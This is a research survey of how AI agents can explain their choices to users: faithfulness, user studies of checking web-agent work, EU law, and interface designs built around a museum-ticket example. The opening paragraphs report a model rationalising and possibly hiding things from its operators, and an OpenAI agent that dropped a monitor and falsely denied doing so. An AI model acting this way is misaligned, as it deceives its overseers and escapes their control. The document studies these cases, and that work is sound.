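Mythos 5's claims about simulation fit rationalisation best. The mistakes favoured its plan, and its actions mostly stayed the same when the evidence changed. The evidence for deception is weaker. The rise from 13% to 27% in the private condition suggests that the model held something back from its operators, but Anthropic says the effect is not large, and calling a question private may hint that there is something to confess. Readouts of the model's internal activity gave only weak signs of a mismatch with its statements,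 and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

Anthropic also argues that because Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers, at least one can't have been an honest report of its beliefs. That follows only if the model had a settled belief to report. If it works out each answer from scratch using the question and the text so far, as the effects of wording and of the summary suggest, it could contradict itself without concealing anything. Nisbett and Wilson's account implies the same about people, since someone who explains an action with whatever theory seems plausible at the time may sincerely give a different reason the next day.

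The published evidence shows that the OpenAI agent's denial was false, but not how it came about. The agent had passed the work to another agent, so in principle it could have been unaware of the change. That seems less likely because, according to Help Net Security, both agents took the instructions as permission to drop the monitor. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to run paired tests, resample the agents' behaviour from the same point and examine their activations to find out whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it.

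## What makes an explanation useful to the person reading it

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who gets it. If the ticket agent gave its user an accurate record of everything that influenced the purchase, the user might read for an hour before finding the part about the missing refund. Other explanations reveal little about the agent's process but still help, because they contain facts that the reader can check and use. The quality of an explanation therefore depends on what the reader is trying to do.

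### Four jobs for an explanation

Someone overseeing an agent may want to predict its next choice, catch an error, correct its assumptions about what they want, or decide whether to approve an action. Researchers can test how well an explanation serves each purpose.

| The reader wants to | A test of the explanation | What would help with the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next choice | Readers guess what the agent will do in new cases, then researchers run those cases | "I take the first seller with a suitable ticket" |
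| Catch an error | Readers judge a mixture of right and wrong results | "The ticket is for Saturday", if the user asked for Sunday |
| Correct a preference | Readers give the agent an instruction, then researchers check whether its later choices fit what the readers wanted | "I treated a refund as worth less than $4" |
| Decide on approval | Readers approve or refuse, then decide again once they know all the facts | "$4 cheaper, but no refund" |

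None of these sentences serves all four purposes. "I take the first seller with a suitable ticket" lets the user predict next week's purchase, but someone deciding whether to approve this purchase still wouldn't know about the refund.

Every test needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, since people often manage fairly well without one. The test for catching errors also needs to measure separately how often readers accept a wrong result (overreliance) and how often they reject a right one. Suppose an agent gets 90 tasks out of 100 right. Readers who accept everything are correct 90% of the time but catch no errors, so an explanation that only persuaded readers to accept results could look excellent on average accuracy.

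How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical terms may convince a layperson that a diagnosis is sound, while a doctor sees the flaw in it. Sometimes it is best to give no explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car that takes the same detour around construction work every day. Once the passenger trusts the decision, another explanation would waste their time.

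### Satisfaction and empty explanations

Asking readers whether they liked an explanation or trust the agent is much easier than testing what they can do. But trust is useful only if the agent deserves it. Winikoff's participants trusted a robot more after contrastive explanations than after full ones, but they never saw it behave badly. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answers were wrong. Adding information does not always help, since Anderson and colleagues' participants sometimes made their worst predictions with the fullest display.

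Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested whether satisfaction tracks quality at all by giving people "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but only restate what the reader already knows. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. An actionable explanation gives the reader new information to use in later cases. For the museum ticket, "I bought the ticket that best met your needs" would be placebic, and "I bought the cheaper ticket, which you can't return" would be actionable.

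In the chess experiment, online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with an assistant that recommended the best move whenever they made a wrong one. They then tackled up to five puzzles alone. Every puzzle turned on a fork, which attacks two pieces at once, or a pin, which stops a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. One group saw only the recommended moves. A second also saw placebic sentences such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Shymanski and colleagues scored each puzzle as

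score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so that people did best by solving it quickly and with few mistakes.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) repeated the comparison with 189 people, who chose the age at which an imaginary person, or each member of a couple, should start claiming US Social Security retirement payments. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. A placebic explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which participants could already see from the answer. The actionable version was that this person has a long lifespan and should therefore claim later to get more each month.

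| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score in practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess score in the test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Retirement error in practice, in years (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Retirement error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people who had read actionable explanations did significantly better than people who had read placebic ones (p = .024 for chess and .0025 for retirement). The evidence that they did better than people given no explanation is weaker. The difference was not significant in chess, and in the retirement task it was significant for the bonus money participants earned for accuracy (p = .036) but not for the size of their errors (p = .073).

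The chess players with placebic explanations are a warning about when to measure. During practice they scored significantly higher than players who got no explanation, and then their average fell by 21% once they were alone. A researcher who had stopped after the practice session would have concluded that the empty sentences worked. (The scores leave out about 44% of the test attempts, which were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. The share was similar in all three groups, so this probably didn't create the difference between them.)

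Satisfaction ratings hardly reflected any of this. In the retirement experiment, the two groups with explanations were almost equally satisfied with the agent, and a statistical test confirmed that their ratings differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The chess players' ratings didn't differ significantly either. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected placebic explanations to please people more than no explanation, but neither experiment showed this, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that any explanation will satisfy.

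People seemed to judge the explanations by how well they themselves had done. In the retirement task, those who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between error and rating). The ratings differed less between the two kinds of explanation, and that difference was not significant.

Both experiments measured how well participants learned a task, but a person who delegates a ticket purchase isn't trying to get better at buying tickets. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the recommended answers were always right. The results are most relevant to predicting what a system would choose, and they don't show whether an actionable explanation helps someone notice that the system has chosen badly.

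### People checking a web agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Their three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. One of their examples is similar to the museum ticket example. A user can edit the agent's plan so that it prefers a museum's official website to third-party sellers, but must first notice that something needs correcting.

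Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had experience with agents. In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at the same time and could intervene whenever they liked. Together, the participant and the agent got one of nine completed attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when calculating a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

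The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant who also ordered garlic puffs and fries read in the trace that the agent had added all three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer, checking the trace only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

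It was not always clear what counted as an error. A participant whose agent had found five of six tuna recipes thought that was probably good enough. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day, and they wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average or only weekend prices. Some participants also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the options. An explanation can therefore help users discover their preferences as well as express them.

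### A reasonable process as grounds for a wrong answer

The next study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a short justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available beside them. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm.

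| Display | Success on wrong answers | Success on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The flowchart was worst at exposing wrong answers. Participants who accepted one most often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The process may well have been reasonable, but an agent can visit the right sites in the right order and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the part that went well. Others accepted wrong answers because there was evidence for them on the screen, although they hadn't looked through all of it.

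(Models can apparently have the same trouble, since the automated monitor in Exame's report missed more violations when it could read the full reasoning.)

Removing the process altogether didn't suit people either. When they had the specification, participants went back to the full trace eight times to work out what had happened, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Their preferences were a poor guide to what they found useful. They ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference, but the eight people who also ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking answers put it first on average.

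The specification's lead over the flowchart is suggestive at best. Their success rates of 65% and 39% are consistent with 15 and 9 successes out of 23 judgements, a difference of six. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification's may have been easier, and eight of the 12 participants had already used the agent in the opening study.

### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers, using this design for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

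The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual results:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

The effect size is g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s, where M₁ is the average with the new design, M₀ is the average with the old one, and s is the standard deviation of the two sets of results combined. J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new design and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and J was about 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (−41.2) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

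| | Old display | New design | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages fit 13 wrong answers caught out of 24 with either display. Participants also rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. Overreliance therefore stayed at 11 out of 24, or 46%. Participants who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident, rating their confidence below the middle of the scale on average with the old display and above it with the new one. This is a problem because doubt is what makes people look again.

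The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers marked each requirement by hand, following the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly showed it as met. Participants then saw a completed checklist that contained the agent's mistake. Many of them checked the parts where an error would be easy to see, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked errors elsewhere.

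The study shows that experienced users miss errors of this kind and that some of them cite a sensible process as their reason. With only twelve participants, it cannot measure how much a display helps. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study found no meaningful improvement but does not rule one out. If participants catch 13 of 24 errors (54%) with one display, they would have to catch around 80% with another for the difference to stand out clearly from chance.

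The interval for the gain in speed includes zero, so the result is promising but not established. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and that result is based on 11 missed errors per display, with some people contributing more than one. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Someone who does that hardly needs the explanation, so this may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

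### Actionable but unfaithful

Perhaps faithfulness matters less if explanations are judged by how well readers perform with them. Herrewijnen and colleagues take a position close to this on self-explanations, the reasons a language model gives for its own output. They describe these as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very useful, and propose also judging them by whether they help people make informed decisions and act effectively.

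They argue in part that faithfulness is hard to test. A model's answer can vary randomly between runs, and it can change because of a missing comma. It can also stay the same after researchers delete the words it supposedly depended on, because the model falls back on what it learned in training.

Three uses have been suggested for self-explanations. A model could translate a technical explanation into ordinary language for people who couldn't follow the original. It could supply arguments for a person to weigh, such as the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and leave the decision to the doctor. Or several models could argue for different views to broaden a group's discussion. Only the first use requires faithfulness, because the translation must match the original explanation. The other two don't, because an argument can be sound whatever led the model to produce it.

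An unfaithful explanation leads the user to correct the wrong thing. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. But they also advise treating self-explanations as arguments rather than faithful accounts of a model's reasoning. The two positions are in tension, because people can safely act on an argument if the facts in it are true.

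The museum ticket example suggests where each side is right. Suppose the agent always takes the first result, but tells its user before paying, "The reseller is $4 cheaper, and I thought that mattered more than a refund." The user can check the price and the refund terms, decide that saving $4 isn't worth the risk, and refuse the purchase. It doesn't matter for that decision that the agent never compared the tickets, since the same sentence would have been just as useful coming from a stranger.

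Suppose the user tries to correct the agent by telling it that a refund is worth $10. The next week, the museum happens to come first in the list, and the agent buys the refundable ticket. The user concludes that the correction worked. A week later, the reseller is back on top, and the agent buys from the reseller again. The explanation was actionable in that the user knew what to do with it, but it led the user to give an instruction about a comparison the agent doesn't make.

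A blunter instruction, such as "Buy only refundable tickets", might have worked. It states the result the user wants, and an agent may follow it regardless of how it chose before. Unfaithful reasons do the most damage when users try to adjust the reason they were given instead of stating the result they want.

The Microsoft studies include a real case with the same structure. For an aquarium where visitors must tick a box to get the residents' price, the agent consistently assumed the family did not live in Washington State. For a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed the user did live there. Neither assumption can have come from knowing where the user lived, and the page layout is a likelier cause. Telling the user "I assumed you are not a resident" would let them correct the aquarium price, but it wouldn't warn them that the agent may make the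 opposite assumption on the next site.

So the dispute depends on when researchers measure the result. If they look only at the reader's immediate decision, an unfaithful explanation can score well as long as it gives true facts about the options. If they follow the agent's later choices, a correction based on a false reason will tend to fail, and the explanation will score badly even without a separate test of its faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose, but haven't run, experiments that compare people's accuracy, workload and harmful overrides with and without explanations. Those measures would need to cover several choices in a row to catch the false success with the museum ticket.

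Auditing is harder to fit into their position, because an auditor who wants to know why an agent acted needs more than a good argument for the action. They suggest that self-explanations could help developers, regulators and affected people examine or contest an agent's decisions afterwards, but add that these explanations are not enough by themselves for fully autonomous systems in high-stakes settings.

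### What EU law requires

Two EU rules give people a right to an explanation, but both concern decisions about a person rather than purchases an agent makes on its user's behalf. The right under the General Data Protection Regulation, which is already in force, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. In its February 2025 judgment in Case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person can require a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation applied to their data. Providing a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, but it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human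 takes part. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 makes Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define the category. How far people can already rely on Article 86 therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

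## How an interface can show reasons and rejected options

The caption "cheapest option" leaves out the museum, the refund and the order of the list. An interface could show all of these, but each one takes some of the user's attention, and some are much better evidence than others. Chaduvula and colleagues propose packaging an explanation with the evidence behind it, such as tool calls and their results, and some sign of how far to trust it, such as whether the agent behaves the same way when someone replays the run.

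### A table of options

The plainest way to show a rejected option is to list it beside the chosen one.

| Option | Price | Refund | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | $44 | No | Chosen |
| Museum's official site | $48 | Yes | Passed over because it costs $4 more |
| Ask the user first | – | – | No sign that the agent considered this |

Software can fill the price and refund columns from the search results without using the model, and the user can check both. The outcome column is harder to fill because it gives the criterion that decided between the options. If the software fills it by finding a difference between the rows, the entry will be true of the tickets but may have nothing to do with the agent's choice. The entry needs supporting evidence from the agent's scores, the agent's text or a test.

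The third row matters because readers may assume that the agent weighed every option in the table, so any option that the interface added for comparison needs a label. A hotel search might return 200 results, too many to show comfortably in a table, so someone has to choose which rejected options to include.

### Criteria the user never set

In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. One agent was built on an OpenAI model and the other on an Anthropic model. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth, some to long-term resilience, and some set no priority. Each agent ran each prompt six times, which gave 36 reports.

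Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it. Neither agent asked what the priority meant, and the two judged it differently. Among the growth reports, four from the OpenAI agent ranked Microsoft higher after allowing for risk or predictability, while two from the Anthropic agent ranked Alphabet higher because it was growing faster. The other six didn't name a winner on growth. On resilience, all nine reports that named a winner chose Microsoft. The OpenAI agent cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, and the Anthropic agent cited its credit ratings.

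The statement "I gave priority to growth, as you asked" would therefore have been true of reports with opposite conclusions. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that an agent should name the criterion behind each judgement in a report and indicate whether the user selected it or the agent proposed it. The agent could also show its proposed criteria before starting, so the user can change them or save them for next time. Sharma and Suchdev haven't tested these designs, and they acknowledge that reviewing criteria takes effort. Their evidence also comes from only one comparison on one day.

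For the ticket, the line would be "Lowest price (the agent's criterion)". Even a user who reads no further would learn that nobody asked for the lowest price.

An interface can link each criterion to the evidence behind it. In four of the Anthropic agent's resilience reports, Sharma and Suchdev could follow credit ratings from a search query to a cited page to the final judgement. The OpenAI agent's citations gave only the address of a document, so nobody could tell which passage supported a sentence. Because web pages change, the interface has to store copies of the cited pages. The links establish that a fact was available to the agent, but Sharma and Suchdev point out about their own example that a criterion can appear at every step without having caused the conclusion.

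An interface should give assumptions their own lines, because users in the Microsoft studies often missed them. Some assumptions can be confirmed from the log. For example, if the agent entered "adult" in a form, it assumed an adult ticket. "I assumed you wouldn't need a refund" can't be checked this way, so the interface can present it only as the agent's claim. It is still worth showing, because the user can correct it before paying.

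### A control for asking "why not this one?"

A table can't list every foil a user might have in mind, so an interface might let the user ask about one. The answer is more reliable if something other than a language model works it out. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates the user's question into formal terms, planning software computes the answer, and the language model translates it back.

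The software looks for conflicts. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest possible. Suppose the current plan achieves the goals in T and the user asks why it doesn't achieve g. The answer consists of the smallest sets among

{ C \ {g} : C is a conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ {g} }

Suppose the ticket buyer wants the right day, a price under $45 and a refundable ticket. The only conflict is {under $45, refundable}, meaning that no ticket meets both goals. The current plan meets the first two goals, and the user asks why the ticket isn't refundable. Removing "refundable" from the conflict leaves {under $45}, so the answer is "A refundable ticket would cost $45 or more." This is correct even if the agent just took the first result, because it describes the tickets and not how the agent chose one.

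Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people recruited online. Participants planned a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 possible goals, each worth points, and had 15 minutes to get the highest total they could. There were 224 conflicts among the goals. One group of 65 chose from a fixed set of questions and got answers from templates. The other 66 typed their own questions or clicked on suggested ones, and a language model handled the translation.

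| | Templates | Language-model dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The dialogue and template groups' scores did not differ significantly, but the dialogue group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. The dialogue group asked half as many questions as the template group, partly because one typed question could trigger several queries to the planner. People in the dialogue group who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), possibly because keener participants may have both asked more and scored better. There was no such pattern in the template group.

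People in an earlier pilot struggled to think of questions, and in the main study 61.7% of the dialogue group's questions came from the suggestions. People would probably use a "why not?" button beside each rejected option more than an empty text box.

The translation is the weak point. The language model handled 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether it reported the planner's answers accurately. A misreported answer would look to the user like one the planner had computed.

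An easier method is to have a language model argue for the rejected option. Microsoft's design pattern *Contrastive explanations* puts a case for the system's answer beside a case against it, to discourage people from accepting the answer too readily. In its example, the system correctly accepts a claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. The case against this answer is that more than one spacecraft must have been there because people have discussed future missions. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users. A model asked to defend the museum will produce some argument, and the user can weigh any facts in it, but the argument is not evidence of why the agent rejected the museum.

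### Running the choice again

A button could also rerun the purchase with one input changed, such as the order of the sellers. This can reveal an influence that the agent never mentioned, but a single rerun reveals very little, because the agent may choose differently even with the same inputs. In Sharma and Suchdev's study, two reports from the Anthropic agent shared on average only 5% of their cited sources, and the priority in the prompt had no detectable effect on which sources it cited. A user who changed one word and got different sources could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the word.

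A reliable answer takes many runs. With 48 runs for each order of the sellers, the agent has to repeat the step 96 times to explain a $4 difference. Developers could instead run these tests in advance on saved pages and show the result as a general habit, such as "This agent often favours the first seller." The message should include the number of runs. It describes how the agent tends to choose on similar pages, so the particular purchase may have been an exception.

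### Reasons recorded at the time and reasons written on request

An interface can save the agent's reason when it makes each choice, or have the agent write one when the user asks. Saving reasons uses storage at every step, and users will never look at most of them. Writing a reason on request requires no work until a user asks, and the agent can tailor it to the alternative the user has in mind (the foil).

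A saved reason has one guarantee that a later one lacks, which is that it existed before the outcome. The agent can't have invented it after learning that the ticket was a mistake. (It may still have written the reason to suit a choice it had already settled on.)

Software can mix original and replacement reasons together, as it did for the agents simulated by Magistrali and Shani, which couldn't tell them apart. The share of actions that contradicted the original reason fell from 27.2% to 3.3% when the procedure hid the reasons from other agents. A log should keep the original reason and label any replacement as a replacement.

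The input, including the agent's instructions and the search results in their original order, may be the most valuable thing to save, because nobody can test the choice later without it. The options and any scores are the next most valuable, followed by the text. Some commercial models return text that the developer can't read. Anthropic, for example, returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response so that the model can continue from it. The developer can store that copy but can't show the reasoning to a user or an auditor.

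### Making the agent compare before it acts

A developer might require the agent to write out its options and a verdict before any purchase. This comparison then becomes part of the input for the tool call, so it may constrain what the agent buys. Like any written reasoning, it may also have no effect, for example if the choice of reseller was already fixed before the model began writing.

Some experiments show that written reasoning can steer an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving around simple text-based grid worlds. When the researchers inserted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act, the action followed the inserted text. Editing the model's activations during the reasoning gave them much less control.

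*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) used 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. When given a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model chose the action that the rationale supported 81.75% of the time. After training to judge which of two actions is better, the model did so 28.25% of the time.

But these texts came from outside the decision. An agent's own comparison will usually favour what it would have done anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison had any effect. Removing the rationale is a better test. When the trained model had to choose without writing one, its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75%. Writing a rationale therefore changed some choices, though the model still chose correctly most of the time without one.

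The two results for the trained model also suggest a trade-off. An agent that always follows its written comparison is easier to explain but also easier to mislead, for example if a seller's sales talk gets into the comparison. Resisting bad reasons makes an agent safer, but it also makes the agent's text a less reliable guide to what it will do.

Part of the gap may arise because the agent's verdict doesn't follow from its reasons. The poker agents Wang studied often broke the rule they had just written down. Telling one of them to apply its rule mechanically raised its agreement with the reference actions from 60.6% to 68.8%. For a comparison as simple as a price limit, a developer can have the software apply the rule instead. The choice then always follows the rule, although the agent may still supply a wrong price.

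### Self-auditing

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, go beyond requiring a comparison. In their method, SAVER, the agent must check and correct its reasoning before it acts:

1. The model writes four versions of its reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or starting from assumptions.
2. The software selects two versions, favouring a pair with different structures.
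3. An auditor looks in each version for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, unjustified inferences and contradictions.
4. The model rewrites only the faulty steps. The audit and repair repeat for up to ten rounds, or until the auditor finds no more faults.
5. The agent commits to the version with the best score for quality, less a penalty for any remaining faults.

Yuan and colleagues measure the share of unfaithful steps in a piece of reasoning with L steps as

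U = (number of steps with support below ε) / L

where support runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5. The table gives results for a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| | Exactly correct answers | Steps flagged as unfaithful | Reasoning with no flagged fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 38.3% | 27.4% | 24.9% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 9.1% | 81.4% |
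| SAVER without the audit | 43.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| SAVER without the repair | 44.0% | 37.6% | 33.7% |

SAVER's answers were better than those from ordinary reasoning, but the audit and the repair don't explain the improvement, since removing either one left accuracy almost unchanged. They did make the text much cleaner. The repaired steps may have had little influence on the answers, or the repairs may have made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. At least one repair did matter, when the audit made the model replace its guess of 3,700 for an arena's capacity with a figure from a source.

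Yuan and colleagues also use "faithful" differently, to mean that the available evidence supports a step, whether or not that step influenced the decision. "The reseller is $4 cheaper" would pass the audit even if the agent had picked the reseller only because it was listed first. The same auditing protocol guides the repairs and produces the figures for flagged steps, which favours SAVER. The tests covered question answering with models of up to 8 billion parameters, not purchases or other actions.

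An audit like this could catch a price that isn't on the page, which would be useful before a large payment. It requires several drafts and repeated checks for each decision, and Yuan and colleagues concede that this may be unnecessary in simple cases.

### Raw or summarised reasoning in current products

Raw reasoning shows exactly what the model wrote, but few users will read something that long. A summary is quicker to read, but another model has chosen what to keep. With most large commercial models, product designers can't choose between the two.

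According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models switched to summaries. On several newer models, asking for the internal reasoning as part of the answer may now lead to a refusal. Google also offers summaries, which its developer documentation calls "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Some models do return the full reasoning, including OpenAI's downloadable models and the models that DeepSeek hosts. According to DeepSeek's developer guide *Thinking Mode*, its models return the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer.

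Even a summary may be unavailable. Anthropic's newer models determine whether a request needs written reasoning, so an easy choice such as the ticket may produce none to summarise. Technical faults can also remove the summary. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes one setting that began returning empty summaries on several models while the other settings still worked. An interface should therefore be able to display "No reasoning available", and if it asks the model for a reason later, it should label that reason as written afterwards.

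### When to explain, and which choices

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) catalogued the decisions that designers of these agents have to make. They reviewed 11 agents and interviewed eight practitioners, then watched 20 people book holiday rentals and shop with an "agent" that a researcher was secretly operating. Six of the catalogue's 21 headings are about explaining what the agent does. An interface can preview the next step, describe each action and the reasoning behind it as the agent works, and keep a history for later. Liang and colleagues add that someone who is watching the agent needs a different display from someone who is doing something else.

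AgentUXlab lets designers make several versions of an agent for one website and run them in a browser. In a study, 14 people used the tool. This work describes the design choices but doesn't measure which ones help users make better decisions, so the case for any particular timing still rests mostly on argument.

An explanation shown before an action can prevent a mistake, but it interrupts the user and delays the task. One shown during the action helps only if the user is watching. One shown afterwards does not interrupt the user, but it comes too late unless the user can undo the action or wants to change the next one.

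The timing of an explanation should therefore depend on whether the user can reverse the action, which can differ between options at the same step. The agent can buy the museum's refundable ticket first and explain later, but it needs to tell the user that the reseller's ticket is non-refundable before paying for it.

OpenAI's agent follows a similar rule. According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, it asks permission before "actions of consequence", and the user can interrupt it or take over the browser at any point. OpenAI's help pages also describe a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. These checks depend on the action's impact and the site, not on whether the agent nearly chose something else or applied a criterion the user never set, which are also good reasons to explain a choice.

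Most steps, such as scrolling down a page, need no explanation. In a design pattern for explaining a single decision, Microsoft recommends an explanation when the user wants to understand the decision or when policy or regulation requires one. Microsoft warns that too much information can overwhelm people, and that the display shouldn't suggest that the same reason applies to other decisions. If the system has low confidence in a decision, Microsoft suggests considering a message about the uncertainty instead. For example, if two sellers were nearly tied, "It was close, and either would do" is a better message than a confident reason.

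### The museum ticket with every line labelled

Suppose the ticket agent scores each seller, and the software always chooses the seller with the higher score but must get the user's approval before making a nonrefundable payment. The approval screen needs only one line, "$4 cheaper than the museum, but no refund", and buttons to buy, switch to the museum or cancel. The user can open the full display from that screen.

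Each line of the explanation has one of four labels. A recorded fact comes from a log, a saved page or a setting. A computed score is a number the software used to make the choice. A tested influence comes from reruns with one input changed. Everything else is the agent's own account. Many agents have no scores, so their explanations should have no score lines. Any numbers the model makes up when asked count as the agent's own account.

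The lines below don't all agree. The agent mentions only price, but the scores also include speed and the refund, and the test shows that the order of the list affects the choice. Since the higher score always wins, the order must affect the scores or which sellers get scored. The display keeps the lines separate because combining them into one sentence would hide which parts have evidence. The figures are invented.

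| What the user sees | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned two sellers, with the reseller first | Recorded fact | Action log |
| Reseller: $44, no refund. Museum: $48, refundable | Recorded fact | Saved copies of both pages |
| You asked for a ticket and set no criteria | Recorded fact | Your request |
| The agent scored two options. Asking which ticket you prefer was not one of them | Recorded fact | Log of scored options |
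| Reseller 11: price 7, refund 0, speed 4 | Computed score | Saved before the choice |
| Museum 10: price 4, refund 4, speed 2 | Computed score | Saved before the choice |
| The agent picked the reseller in 36 of 48 trial runs with the reseller first, and in 14 of 48 with the museum first | Tested influence | Reruns on saved pages, with no real purchases |
| "The reseller is the cheapest option" | Agent's own account | Written before the choice |
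| "I assumed you wouldn't need a refund" | Agent's own account | Written when you asked about the museum |
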